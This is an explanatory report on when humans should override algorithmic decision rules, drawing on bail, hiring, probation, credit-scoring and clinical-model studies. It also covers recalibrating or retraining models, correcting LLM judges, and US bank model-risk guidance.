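Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, argue that bail is a good setting for comparing people with algorithms because judges are supposed by law to predict what a defendant would do if released, and courts make millions of these decisions a year. Angelova and colleagues cite the study as influential evidence that an algorithm can substantially outperform a judge working alone. But a judge who sees the algorithm's recommendation could follow it in most cases and depart from it only with good reason, so the study doesn't settle whether judges should overrule an algorithm.

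To test this, Angelova and colleagues used 37,855 cases from a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States, decided by 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020. The algorithm recommended detention in about 16% of cases. Judges released 54% of those defendants anyway and detained 12% of the defendants the algorithm would have released, overriding it in 18% of cases overall. Courts assigned judges by shift, so defendants arrested at the same time and place got a judge more or less at random.

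The researchers estimated how many defendants would have missed a court date or been arrested again if judges had released everyone below a given risk score. They did this by extending the trend across judges, as in the example of the three officers. They then compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate.

On average, judges' misconduct rates were 2.4 percentage points higher than the algorithm's. An estimated 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. An estimated 69% of judges would have done better by choosing at random whom to release. Angelova and colleagues report the same 90% and 10% in the 2025 *Review of Economic Studies* version.

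The finding about random choice is uncertain. Of the defendants whom judges released, 15.9% missed court or were arrested. If judges had released everyone, an estimated 14.7% would have done so. Since judges released 83% of defendants, these figures imply that only about 9% of the detained defendants would have missed court or been arrested, a lower rate than among those released. But a small error in the 14.7% would change the 9% considerably, and the true figure could be about 20%. The 95% interval for the share of judges who did worse than chance is therefore wide, from about 41% to 97%.

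The conclusion that most judges did worse than the algorithm is much firmer. When the researchers extended the trend only as far as the most lenient judge and assumed the best or worst about everyone else, at least 87% of judges still did worse.

The size of the minority who beat the algorithm is uncertain. With a standard error of 6 points, their share could be close to zero or above 20%. There is good evidence that some judges are consistently better than others, because a judge who did one point worse than the algorithm in the first half of the data was predicted to do about 0.7 points worse in the second. But the estimates for individual judges are too noisy to identify reliably which ones beat the algorithm. The study labels judges "high-skill" if the probability that they do worse than the algorithm is below 90%, so a judge who probably does worse can still qualify. Its comparisons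 of high-skill and low-skill judges are therefore best read as comparing better judges with worse ones.

A lender would have the same trouble identifying its best officers. If 8 of an officer's 100 low-side approvals default, the default rate is 8%, but the 95% interval runs from about 4% to 15%.

### Hiring managers and probation officers

In *Discretion in Hiring* (2015), Hoffman, Kahn and Li studied 15 firms that introduced a job test for low-skilled service workers but still let managers hire against its recommendation. According to Chicago Policy Review's *Testing vs. Discretion*, the study's main measure of a good hire was how long the person stayed. Workers with the top test grade stayed 11% longer than those with the middle grade, and workers hired with the test stayed 15% longer than those hired without it.

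The study tests managers' judgment without data on how rejected candidates would have done. If managers overrule the test because they know something useful, those who overrule it more often should have hires who last at least as long. But among managers with similar applicants, those who appeared to overrule it more often had hires who left sooner on average. This is good evidence against giving those managers more discretion, though a few of them may still have made well-judged exceptions.

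Studies of people serving sentences in the community can observe outcomes for everyone, unlike studies of lending and bail, because everyone is free and can be arrested again. *Risk Assessment Overrides* (Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues, 2020) followed 259,571 people under US federal supervision. A risk tool assigned each person to one of four levels based on 15 factors, and officers could change the level with a supervisor's approval. They changed it for 10.6% of people, nearly always to a higher risk level. The researchers then compared how well the original and changed levels distinguished people who were arrested within two years from those who weren't.

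| Reason for the override | People | AUC before | AUC after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy on sex offences | 12,321 | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| Other policies | 1,931 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Officer's discretion | 13,228 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| All overrides | 27,480 | 0.67 | 0.56 |

The drop to 0.56 overstates how badly officers judge risk. Most of it comes from the policy on sex offences, which put 93% of the people it covered at the highest level. When nearly everyone has the same level, the levels can't rank them, so AUC has to be close to 0.5. The smaller drop for discretionary overrides, from 0.67 to 0.63, is a better measure of officers' own judgment.

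Closer supervision may have prevented some arrests, which would make an officer who correctly spotted a dangerous person look mistaken. Cohen and colleagues reply that the arrest rate for people with overrides was 15.0% under both sets of levels. This doesn't rule out the problem, because both figures count the same people and the same arrests, so they would be equal whatever effect supervision had.

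Their matched comparison is more persuasive. People with overrides had about 60% lower odds of arrest than similar people whom the tool itself had put at the same level. Both groups were officially due the same supervision, so the higher levels set by override probably overstated the risk. The original levels may still have understated it.

The other studies reviewed mostly found that prediction got worse when officers changed the risk level. Guay and Parent (2018) found this in a Canadian sample, even though officers lowered the level more often than they raised it. McCafferty (2015) also found a decline among 11,008 young people in Ohio, but it was too small to be statistically significant.

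### Why the results differ

Emergency physicians can question a patient and may learn something that the score omits. The bail judges usually decided before the hearing, using a written report, and the hearing itself typically lasted under five minutes. But the report included some facts that the algorithm didn't use, such as signs of mental illness, and the judges could still have made good use of those.

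To test whether the judges' extra information helped, Angelova and colleagues built a model that predicted judges' release decisions from the algorithm's inputs. The better judges' decisions led to lower misconduct rates than the model's would have, which suggests that the extra information helped them. The worse judges' decisions led to higher rates than the model's would have, so whatever else they considered seems to have added noise. In a survey, the worse judges gave more importance to demographic factors such as race, while the better judges gave more to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources.

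Contact with the person doesn't guarantee that an approver is right to depart from the rule. In a study of atrial fibrillation cited by Angelova and colleagues, Abaluck and others (2021) found that measurable differences between patients didn't justify most of doctors' departures from treatment guidelines.

Some approvers count the same fact twice. *Examining Overrides of Risk Classifications for Offenders on Federal Supervision* (Cohen, Pendergast and VanBenschoten, 2016) found that officers cited substance abuse in 35% of discretionary overrides. They also cited employment and criminal history. The risk tool already scored all three. An officer who raises someone's risk level for a reason already in the score will tend to overstate the risk.

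Selective labels affect approvers as well as researchers. A loan officer hears about bad loans she approved but never learns that an applicant she rejected would have repaid. She can become steadily more cautious without knowing how many good loans she has turned down. An emergency physician is more likely to discover both kinds of mistake, since a specialist examines the patients she admits and some of those she sends home come back.

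People can draw the wrong lesson even when they get feedback. After a defendant on release was arrested for a serious violent offence, the worse bail judges became more likely to detain other defendants with low algorithmic risk scores. The misconduct rate among the defendants they released did not detectably change. None of these studies tests whether better feedback would have improved the overrides, so the role of feedback is plausible but unproven.

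A probation officer is more likely to face criticism when a low-risk person commits a crime than for supervising someone too closely. That may help explain why nearly all federal overrides were upward. Workload may matter too. According to the 2016 article, officers cited electronic location monitoring in 13% of discretionary overrides and collecting financial penalties in 10%. Both reasons have more to do with managing a case than with the risk of a new crime.

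A recommendation can change an approver's incentives. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared bail decisions made with and without a recommendation. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases, perhaps because a judge who follows one is less exposed to blame if the defendant commits a crime. Public pressure also affects how often judges follow recommendations. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election followed detention recommendations much more often just before the vote, then returned to their usual rate. Defendants' misconduct changed little, so the fall in overrides was not a sign of better decisions.

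The child-maltreatment hotline is the most favourable case for human discretion, but workers there could notice a fault in its score. *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* points out that when the tool miscalculated welfare histories, workers could still see the correct ones in their own data systems. They could therefore compare a suspiciously low score with the record of earlier reports.

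The hotline study also differs from the others because De-Arteaga and colleagues measured whether workers followed incorrect scores, not whether children were safer as a result. The bail algorithm had no comparable fault, so the judges using it had fewer easy mistakes to correct. An organisation can reasonably use approvers to catch broken inputs without giving them wide discretion over scores that are working properly.

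### Aims that the outcome leaves out

Approvers can object that these studies judge them on only part of their job. The objection is often fair:

| Study | Outcome used | An aim it may leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Alur and colleagues | Urgent treatment, death or return to hospital | Whether the patient can cope at home |
| Angelova and colleagues | Missed court dates and new arrests | The harm that detention does to a defendant's family |
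| Hoffman and colleagues | How long a worker stays | How the worker treats colleagues |
| Cohen and colleagues | Any new arrest within two years | How serious the new offence is |
| De-Arteaga and colleagues | Whether the score was a correct estimate | What happened to the child |

The objection is particularly strong for the policy on sex offences. A probation service may want to watch someone closely because a new offence would be terrible, even if it is unlikely. Counting all arrests equally makes that policy look like a mistake about probability, even if the service chose it because of the potential harm.

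The objection that judges may have other aims is weaker for bail. In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, the law required judges to consider only the risk of missed court dates and new arrests, so a judge with other aims was departing from the job as defined. The same comparison would be much harder for sentencing, where judges may legally pursue several aims. The researchers also checked whether judges were giving more weight to serious crimes. When they weighted each kind of misconduct by its estimated cost to society, 91% of judges did worse than the algorithm, almost the same share as without the weighting.

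The judges also didn't seem to be giving up accuracy for racial fairness. About a third of them produced smaller racial gaps than the algorithm among defendants who posed the same risk, and the more accurate judges also tended to be fairer. These checks cover the most likely alternative aims but can't cover them all.

Suppose that 3 of the 45 applicants in the "rule only" group would have defaulted, compared with 5 of the 45 whom the officers approved in their place. The officers' choices then lead to two extra defaults a month, which cost the lender $4,000 if each default costs $2,000. The officers say that they were turning down people who would have repaid only by falling behind on their rent, and the lender can test that explanation.

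The lender could ask someone who doesn't know the decisions to read all 90 files and look for signs of this. If the reader finds them in 30 of the rejected files and 8 of the approved ones, the officers seem to be protecting such applicants, at a cost of about $180 for each of the additional 22. If the numbers are 20 and 18, the officers' explanation doesn't match their decisions.

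## Choosing between a new cut-off, recalibration, a rewritten rule and retraining

If repayment records support the 30-point deduction that officers make for self-employed applicants, the lender should change the rule. Otherwise, it should keep the rule and tell officers to stop making the deduction.

| What the lender finds | Remedy | Does the order of cases change? |
|---|---|---|
| Officers are wrong or inconsistent | Guide or retrain the officers | No |
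| Some inputs are faulty | Repair the data and score the files again | Only for affected files |
| The order is good but the line is in the wrong place | Move the cut-off | No |
| The order is good but the predicted risks are too high or low | Recalibrate | No |
| The rule omits a policy or pursues the wrong goal | Rewrite its filters, weights or goal | Yes |
| The score orders applicants badly | Retrain the model, with new inputs if necessary | Yes |
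| The rule makes dangerous errors that nobody can fix quickly | Withdraw it | No ranking until repaired |

Fixing data faults comes first, because they distort every later measurement. A changed mix of applicants has no single remedy, since the lender may only need more officers for the harder files, or the score may rank the new applicants badly.

Rewriting the rule is often quick. In the earlier list of reason codes, 12 of the 50 high-side overrides followed a policy on recent bankruptcies. If a new filter rejected exactly those 12 applicants, the rule would recommend 188 approvals and officers would overturn 38 of them, lowering the high-side rate from 25% to 20%. The rule can also reorder applicants without changing the model if it is given a new goal, such as ranking them by expected loss instead of chance of default.

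Guidance for approvers can be just as specific. Some of the federal supervision officers raised people's risk levels because of substance abuse that the risk tool had already counted. A list of the factors in the score might have prevented that.

Withdrawal may be temporary. *Emerging algorithmic bias* (Davis, Dorn and colleagues, 2025) describes how changes in patients and their symptoms early in the coronavirus pandemic raised the number of alerts from a sepsis model by 43%. Users then disabled the model for a time.

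### Why recalibration can't correct a wrong order

Recalibration replaces each score s with a new value g(s), where g is an increasing function. A higher s always gives a higher g(s), so applicants stay in the same order. AUC also stays the same, because it depends only on which applicant in each pair ranks higher.

Applying a cut-off to the recalibrated score can't help either, because approving everyone whose old score is at least c is the same as approving everyone whose new score is at least g(c). The lender can still only approve the top part of the same list, which it could have done by moving the old cut-off. In the earlier example of ten ranked cases, the approvers chose those at ranks 1, 2, 4 and 7. Every cut-off on that list gives at least two overrides, with or without recalibration.

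The simplest recalibration adds a constant to the log-odds of default. Adding 0.69 doubles everyone's odds, so a 2% risk becomes 3.9% and a 10% risk becomes 18.2%. This matters if the lender uses the probabilities to set interest rates, or has a policy of rejecting anyone whose risk is above 5%. A second kind also multiplies the log-odds by a constant, which spreads the predictions out or draws them together. (If that constant were negative the whole order would reverse, but a score that needs this is worse than useless.)

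*External validation of models for predicting cumulative live birth* shows the difference between recalibration and relearning in a model for couples having fertility treatment. Recalibration shrank every weight by about a quarter, so the features kept their relative importance. Relearning changed each weight separately, so the ranking of couples could change. For example, male-factor infertility went from lowering a couple's predicted chance of a birth to slightly raising it.

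### Recalibrating segments separately

The proof holds only if the lender applies the same function to every applicant's score. Suppose repayment records support the 30-point deduction, and the lender applies it only to self-employed applicants. A self-employed applicant who scored 700 now has 670 and falls below an employee with 680. Applicants keep their order within each group, but the order between the groups changes. In effect, the lender has added employment status to the rule with a weight of −30.

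Recalibration can change the order of applicants when a lender has several models and recalibrates only one of them. In the OCC's example of an application system with seven models, adjusting only the model for thin credit files would move those applicants relative to everyone else. The order can also change if the rule combines the recalibrated probability with something else, such as the size of the loan.

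Separate adjustments need enough outcomes in each segment. If two self-employed borrowers default each month, the lender has 24 defaults after a year, and the standard error of their log-odds of default is about 0.2. If each point of score equals 0.02 in log-odds, that is 10 points, so when the lender estimates a deduction of 30 points, the true figure could easily be 10 or 50. US law also forbids lenders from adjusting scores by race or sex.

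A single recalibration for everyone can still affect groups differently. Davis and colleagues followed three models that predict complications after surgery, using 1.7 million operations on US veterans. They recalibrated each model whenever its overall calibration deteriorated, which happened six times for the model of hospital readmission. These updates sometimes narrowed and sometimes widened the gaps in performance between Black and white patients or between women and men. This is probably partly because the researchers kept a fixed probability threshold, 8.8% for readmission. When recalibration raises or lowers everyone's probability, that threshold falls at a different place in the ranking, and one group may have more patients near it than another.

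### A scorecard that lost its power to separate borrowers

Jung, Thomas and So (2015), in *When to rebuild or when to adjust scorecards*, followed a scorecard for more than two million credit card accounts in 2002 and 2003. Each month they divided the accounts into 40 score bands and compared the cardholders in each band who defaulted within a year with those who didn't. They then fitted a straight line:

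log(good borrowers / defaulters) = a + b × score

The slope, b, measures how much safer a borrower is for each extra point. It fell from 0.0269 to 0.0103 in two years. The other figures below follow from the two lines.

| | January 2002 | December 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Intercept (a) | −1.47 | 3.14 |
| Slope (b) | 0.0269 | 0.0103 |
| Good borrowers per defaulter at a score of 200 | 50 | 182 |
| Good borrowers per defaulter at a score of 280 | 429 | 414 |
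| Odds ratio between 280 and 200 | 8.6 | 2.3 |

The odds ratio between the two scores is exp(80 × b). This doesn't depend on the cut-off, so changing the cut-off can't restore the ratio of 8.6. Recalibration could make the scores match the new odds, but the odds for the same two borrowers would still differ by a factor of only 2.3. Because the distribution of scores hardly changed, the flatter line also means that the scores rank borrowers less accurately. Applying the two lines to the published share of accounts in each band gives an AUC of roughly 0.8 at the start and 0.6 at the end.

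The lender wasn't necessarily losing more money. High scorers were about as safe as before, while low scorers had become much safer. If a default costs D and a good borrower earns L, lending breaks even when there are D/L good borrowers for each defaulter, which puts the most profitable cut-off at:

c = (log(D/L) − a) / b

If a default costs the lender 50 times what it earns from a good borrower, this cut-off falls from 200 to about 75. Almost everyone scores above 75, so by the end of 2003 the lender's best policy would have been to accept nearly all of them. The new cut-off is right, but the scorecard is then of little use for selecting borrowers.

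### When to rebuild

Jung and colleagues treat maintenance as a decision that the lender makes every month. It knows the intercept, the slope and the current cut-off, and it can do one of three things:

- do nothing, and receive this month's expected profit plus the discounted value of carrying on from next month;
- pay R to change the cut-off, then carry on with the same scorecard;
- pay B to rebuild the scorecard, then carry on with the new one.

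The best choice is the one with the highest total value, counting all future months. (The slides for the study, *When to Rebuild or When to Recalibrate Scorecards*, define B and R the other way round, but their equation matches the paper's.) The researchers calculated the best choice for every combination of intercept, slope and cut-off on a grid. With a default costing 250 times R and a good borrower earning 5 times R, the results were:

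| Cost of rebuilding (B/R) | Rebuild | Change the cut-off | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.4% | 69.8% | 1.8% |
| 90 | 19.0% | 78.9% | 2.0% |
| 180 | 13.9% | 83.9% | 2.1% |

As rebuilding becomes more expensive, the lender should tolerate a flatter slope before it rebuilds. More expensive defaults have the opposite effect. With B/R at 180, the rebuild share rises from 13.9% to 25.1% if a default costs 5,000 times R instead of 250 times R. Jung and colleagues also prove that, if a steeper slope this month makes a steeper slope next month more likely, the best policy is to rebuild whenever the slope is at or below a threshold, which can depend on the intercept.

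The percentages are shares of the grid and don't show how often a lender should act. The grid has 40 possible cut-offs, and for most combinations of intercept and slope only one of them is best. Doing nothing can therefore be right in only about one state in 40, or 2.5%, before subtracting the states that call for a rebuild. This accounts for nearly all of the "do nothing" column. Jung and colleagues argue from their results that lenders should change cut-offs much more often than they do, but a lender that has just moved to the best cut-off may be able to leave it there for months.

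The model probably also overstates the benefit of rebuilding. It gives a rebuilt scorecard an intercept of 2.3 and a slope of 0.024, which together imply a default rate of about 0.05% among cardholders, compared with about 0.4% on the December 2003 line. Rebuilding a scorecard can't lower borrowers' risk of default, although it can help lenders sort them more accurately. The model also assumes that the slope falls by the same amount each month on average, but about four-fifths of the actual fall came in the first year.

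Its most useful idea is to plan for the scorecard's ageing when choosing a cut-off. Suppose changing the cut-off costs $5,000 in staff time, and the applicants just below this month's best cut-off would lose the lender $2,000 now, break even next month and make money after that. If the lender is already making a change, it should include those applicants, because accepting the $2,000 loss avoids paying $5,000 for a second change soon afterwards. An earlier case study, *Time varying or static cut-offs for credit scorecards* (Jung, Thomas and So, 2013), found that adjusting cut-offs as a scorecard aged reduced costs, in some cases considerably.

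### The smallest sufficient update

Medical researchers have a formal way to choose between recalibration and relearning. Vergouwe, Nieboer and colleagues (2017), in *A closed testing procedure to select an appropriate method*, compare four versions of a model on new patients whose outcomes are known: the original, one with a new intercept, one with a new intercept and slope, and one with every weight relearned. The procedure works like this:

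1. Test whether the relearned model fits significantly better than the original. If it doesn't, keep the original.
2. Test whether it fits significantly better than the version with a new intercept. If it doesn't, change only the intercept.
3. Test whether it fits significantly better than the version with a new intercept and slope. If it doesn't, use that version. Otherwise, use the relearned model.

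The order of the tests keeps the chance of an unnecessary update close to the chosen level. In simulations with a 5% level, that chance was 7% or 8% in the smallest samples and 5% or 6% in the largest.

One example was a model that predicts which prostate cancers are slow-growing. Its developers had used clinical patients, 20% of whom had such cancers. Among 278 men whose cancer was found through screening, the figure was 49%, and the model's predictions were far too low. The procedure resulted in a new intercept, which raised the log-odds by 2.58 and so multiplied the odds by 13. This would raise a man's predicted chance from 5% to about 41%.

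Relearning every weight was also significantly better than keeping the original model, so a team that ran only that test would have relearned the weights. But the relearned weights fitted these men too closely. After correction for this overfitting, the relearned model explained less of the variation in outcomes than the version with a new intercept (an R² of 0.21 against 0.25), and its AUC was no higher.

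The procedure can still select a larger update than the improvement justifies. For 822 patients with brain injuries, it selected the relearned model, which had an AUC of 0.85, compared with 0.84 for the original, but an R² of 0.41, compared with 0.42 for the recalibrated version. In the third example, feverish children in an emergency department, relearning raised AUC from 0.76 to 0.77. A lender should look at the size of the improvement as well as the p-value. The procedure also covers only the features already in the model, so it can't show whether a new feature is needed.

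### How much new data relearning needs

Schnellinger, Yang and Kimmel (2021), in *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models*, tested repeated updates to a model that predicts death within a year of a lung transplant. They updated it at different intervals from 2010 to 2015, each time using only the patients since the last update, and then tested it on the next group of patients. Retraining the model meant estimating 15 values from about 60 deaths a quarter.

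| Time between updates | Deaths per value estimated | AUC after relearning | AUC after intercept update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 quarter | 4 | 0.570 | 0.605 |
| 2 quarters | 8 | 0.582 | 0.605 |
| 4 quarters | 16 | 0.592 | 0.603 |
| 8 quarters | 32 | 0.601 | 0.605 |

Without any updates, AUC was 0.603, so relearning the model every quarter made the ranking worse. The relearned model came close to the original only with two years of new data. Closed testing did little better in the quarterly updates, with an AUC of 0.575. It led to relearning the model five times, although there were only about four deaths for each value.

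The intercept updates appear to have changed the order slightly, which can't happen when every patient receives the same adjustment. This is probably because Schnellinger and colleagues calculated AUC across all quarters together. Patients from different quarters received different adjustments, so their relative order could change, as it can when a lender recalibrates segments separately.

Ma, Jia and Zhang (2026) found similar results in *Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys*. They built a score from a 2015 survey of American school students and applied it to four later surveys. It still ranked students well, with an AUC between 0.852 and 0.860, but overestimated the average risk in three of the four. Relearning the weights from 250 new students lowered AUC by about 0.04. About 10% of students reported an attempt, so a sample of 250 included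 only about 25 who had, for a score with 14 predictors. Changing only the intercept did better than relearning the weights in all 50 repetitions. Even that simple update needed a fair amount of data, since it met the researchers' standard for close calibration in 76% to 88% of repetitions with 1,000 students and 92% to 100% with 2,000.

In both studies, the original order was still as good as any that could be learned from the new data. The studies show that relearning from few cases can damage a good order, but they don't show that recalibration is enough when the order has decayed, as it had for the credit cards. *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide* (2025) makes the same distinction, suggesting recalibration when a model ranks people well but misstates their risk, and more extensive revision when the ranking has to improve.

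A model may need both recalibration and retraining at different times. *Comparison of Methods for Incorporating Related Data When Developing Clinical Prediction Models* (2026) describes a model that predicts kidney injury after a heart procedure. Its developers monitored it for six years, retraining it once and recalibrating it twice. The updated model's predictions stayed more accurate than those of the original, which overestimated the risk.

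With 12 defaults a month and perhaps 15 features, the lender would need about six months of lending to collect five defaults per feature and more than two years to collect 20. If the ranking order has clearly failed before then, the lender can combine new loans with old ones or borrow the repayment records of a similar lender. Adding more old data also helped relearning in the lung-transplant study, where AUC rose from 0.570 to 0.602 when each quarterly update included seven older quarters.

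### The danger of training on overrides

Retraining the model on approvers' decisions is faster than waiting months or years to observe repayment, but it has several problems.

A model trained to predict the approvers' decisions would also learn their mistakes. If officers wrongly deduct 30 points from self-employed applicants, the model will do the same, and more consistently. The override rate will then fall, which will look like success. As in the earlier example of a shared mistake, approvers can disagree less with a rule that copies their errors than with one that has none.

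The retrained model would also learn from decisions that the old rule influenced. Suppose the rule rejects 80% of applicants with short credit histories, while officers who hadn't seen the score would reject 30%. If officers give way to the rule in 40% of their disagreements, the records will show 50% rejected, and a model trained on them will reject about 50%. If officers defer to each new model at the same rate, the next two versions will reject about 38% and 33%. But if they give way 90% of the time, the three successive models will reject about 75%, 70.5% and 66%. The old rule's error can therefore survive several rounds of retraining, even though no officer would have made it independently.

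Training only on repayment avoids copying the approvers, but overrides still affect which outcomes the lender sees. Suppose officers approve 40 of the 800 applicants below the cut-off, picking those with a reassuring fact in their file, and 4 default. If 25% of all 800 would have defaulted, a model that isn't given the reassuring facts will estimate that low scorers default only 10% of the time, and may then recommend hundreds of them.

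The best training data come from applicants the lender approved by lottery, because their outcomes don't depend on anyone's judgment. Blind decisions are a reasonable second choice, particularly for aims that repayment doesn't measure. Ordinary overrides are more useful as leads than as training data. If officers keep citing income they couldn't verify, the lender can start collecting proof of income and test whether it predicts repayment, without assuming the officers were right in each case.

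### Correcting an LLM judge

When people disagree with an LLM judge, its developers can rewrite its rubric, correct its results statistically or train it further.

*Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) describes the rubric approach at Forum AI, a company that evaluates AI systems. Senior experts first judged the same AI outputs and explained their reasoning, and staff turned the explanations into written standards. Other experts then applied the standards independently. If their agreement was too low (Krippendorff's alpha below 0.67), the team looked for ambiguities and revised the wording. The team finalized the standards only once people could apply them consistently. After that, it kept the experts' labels unchanged and adjusted the automated judge to match them.

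The team tested this on AI answers about the news. Two experts sorted about 150 cited sources, which had been kept out of the tuning, into six types. The experts' alpha was 0.83, and the judge's F1 score against their agreed labels was 0.81. For whether an answer was politically neutral, alpha was 0.72 and F1 was 0.86. For the direction in which an answer leaned, alpha was 0.65, just below the team's minimum.

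Goldfarb and colleagues also asked two AI coding agents to write their own rubrics for source quality. The expert-based judge had a kappa of 0.79 with the experts in identifying bad sources, compared with 0.30 and 0.03 for the agents' versions. This doesn't establish their conclusion that prompt engineering can't replace expert reasoning, because the agents saw none of the experts' labels and had only one round of revision, while the team repeatedly tuned its own judge against those labels. The experts' standards also defined what counted as a bad source. Goldfarb and colleagues call the comparison preliminary and plan to test separately how much the expert input contributes.

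Even the expert-based judge was much weaker at ordering whole answers. The Spearman correlation between its scores for each answer's sources and the experts' scores was only 0.37. A team that wants to rank answers should therefore check the ranking directly rather than rely on good agreement about individual labels.

The statistical approach leaves the judge alone and corrects its averages. Prediction-powered inference, as statisticians call it, uses a random sample that people have labelled:

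corrected rate = judge's rate on all outputs + (people's rate − judge's rate) on the sample

Suppose a judge passes 81% of 10,000 outputs. People label 400 of them and pass 73%, while the judge passes 82% of the same 400. The corrected rate is 81 + (73 − 82) = 72%. If the judge and the people disagree on 52 of the 400, the 95% interval is about 3.5 percentage points either way. With the 400 human labels alone, it would be 4.4 points either way, and matching the corrected estimate's precision would take roughly 600 human labels. This gain depends on the judge being reasonably good. If it disagreed with people on a quarter of the outputs, this simple correction would be less precise than using the human labels alone.

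The correction doesn't show which outputs the judge got wrong, so it can't help with approving or rejecting individual cases. It can correct a ranking of systems, but only with a separate labelled sample for each system. In an earlier example, two systems had 70% and 60% acceptable outputs, but the judge passed 62% of the first and 66% of the second because it was biased towards the second system's style. Adding the same correction to both would leave the wrong system first. Separate corrections of +8 and −6 points restore the true rates. With 400 labels for each system, the 10-point gap would have a margin of error of 6 or 7 points.

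Further training adjusts the judge's weights to fit human labels. It can teach the judge distinctions that experts recognise but can't put into words, and it can change verdicts on single cases. But it needs more labels than the other methods, the team may not have access to the weights, and nobody can read the result as they can read a rubric. Training on labels from people who had already seen the judge's scores would repeat the problem with overrides.

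| | Can it change single verdicts? | Can it reorder systems? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revised rubric | Yes | Yes | The judge may not follow it |
| Statistical correction | No | Yes, with a sample for each system | Works only for averages |
| Further training | Yes | Yes | Can learn the labellers' errors |

Revising the rubric is usually the best first step because it also helps the people who check the judge. The team should then test whether the judge follows the new rubric, since the judges in the reversed-criteria experiment often gave the same verdicts as before. If the aim is only to report how often a system fails, the statistical correction takes less work and is more reliable than trying to perfect the judge.

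### Testing the new version beside the old

Before replacing a rule, the lender can run the new version on every application while the old one still makes the recommendations. Officers don't see the new scores, so the scores can't influence them. If each version recommends 200 of 1,000 applicants and 180 of those are the same people, the recommendations differ for 40 applicants, with 20 recommended only by each version.

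Reading these 40 files may be enough to find a serious fault, such as a filter that catches the wrong people. Officers can also review them blind, mixed with files on which the versions agree. If they prefer the new version's choices in 30 of the 40 cases, the new version matches their judgment better, though it may only be reproducing their mistakes.

To find out which version picks better borrowers, the lender needs repayment data. It could assign applicants to the two versions at random, with officers following the recommendations during the test. But if the true default rates are 6% and 5%, it would need about 8,100 borrowers for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At 100 borrowers per version each month, reaching that number would take nearly seven years.

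Testing only the applicants on whom the versions disagree is much faster. Both versions approve the same 180 applicants, so a one-point difference in the overall default rate means a ten-point difference between the two sets of 20 that only one version approves. If 18% of the old version's set and 8% of the new version's set default, about 170 borrowers from each are enough to detect the difference, which takes nine months of lending. The lender has to approve both sets during that time, which adds some defaults, and then wait to see which loans default.

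The lender should decide beforehand what result would justify the change, and test both versions on applications that arrived after it finished training the new model. It should also compare the versions within each main group of applicants, since an update that helps overall can widen the gap between groups. Most of this is easier for an LLM judge, because both versions can score the same human-labelled outputs in an afternoon.

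After the switch, the lender should keep the old version running in the background for a while. If overrides rise, the lender can check whether officers would also have overridden the old version on the same files. It can also return to the old version quickly if the new one fails.

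## How organisations set triggers and assign the decision

A lender with excellent charts can still leave a faulty rule in place if nobody is responsible for acting on an alarm. US bank regulators have given advice on this responsibility since at least 1997, but their newest guidance contains much less about overrides than the texts it replaced.

### US bank guidance before and after April 2026

For 15 years the main text was the Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), which bankers call SR 11-7. Its attachment, which the OCC (2011) also published, treats any override as an indication that the model has limitations or isn't performing as intended. It tells banks to examine why overrides happen and track how the overridden cases turn out. In the regulators' view, a high override rate or consistent improvement from overrides is "often a sign" that the model needs revision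 or redevelopment.

Overrides that consistently improve outcomes are much better evidence of a faulty model than a high override rate. The bail judges in the earlier study overrode the algorithm in 18% of cases, and most of them did worse than it did. But even rare overrides can reveal a fault. If officers approve only 10 of 800 low scorers a month, the low-side override rate is 1.25%, and they approve 240 of these borrowers over two years. If 6 of the 240 default (2.5%), compared with 60 of 600 borrowers just above the cut-off (10%), the officers are finding good applicants whom the rule misses, but a trigger based only on the override rate would not detect this.

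The guidance that replaced SR 11-7 in April 2026, known as SR 26-2, doesn't mention overrides at all. The Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC also softened other parts:

| | 2011 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides | Analyse the reasons and the results | Not mentioned |
| Results persistently outside the bank's thresholds | Adjustment, recalibration or redevelopment "is warranted" | The same responses "may be warranted" |
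| Review of each model | At least once a year | Depends on the model and its use |
| What counts as a model | Quantitative methods based on statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories | Complex quantitative methods based on statistical, economic or financial theories |
| Numerical trigger | None | None |

Supervisors won't criticise banks for ignoring the 2026 guidance, but banks can still face action if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The agencies expect the guidance to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

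The new definition probably excludes a hand-written ranking rule, such as a points table that a manager drew up from experience, unless the points are based on some statistical, economic or financial theory. Such a table could plausibly have qualified in 2011, when the regulators included methods whose inputs rested partly or wholly on expert judgment, provided that the output was a number. The agencies let banks choose suitable controls for tools outside the scope, which include LLM judges, so a lender with a hand-written rule has even more reason to write its own policy.

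On the same day, the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) rescinded the agency's more detailed advice on overrides, a bulletin called *Credit Scoring Models* (1997). The bulletin told each bank to choose its own maximum override rate, report overrides by reason and phase out any kind of override that had not proved effective. The 2026 document also announces plans to ask for comments on how banks use AI, including generative AI.

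In its credit-card manual, which isn't on the OCC's list of withdrawn documents, the FDIC tells examiners to look at the number and types of overrides, their effect on the quality of the bank's loans, and whether managers read the override reports. Examiners also ask whether managers responded appropriately, effectively and in time when a model deteriorated in the past. A bank that monitored its overrides carefully but never acted on them would do badly on the last question.

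### Overrides that drop out of the count

An override limit gives managers a reason to count fewer overrides. In 1997 the OCC described how some banks sent applicants with borderline scores, for example from 190 to 210, to an analyst and then left them out of the override figures. The OCC considered this inappropriate and told banks to measure overrides from the top of that range.

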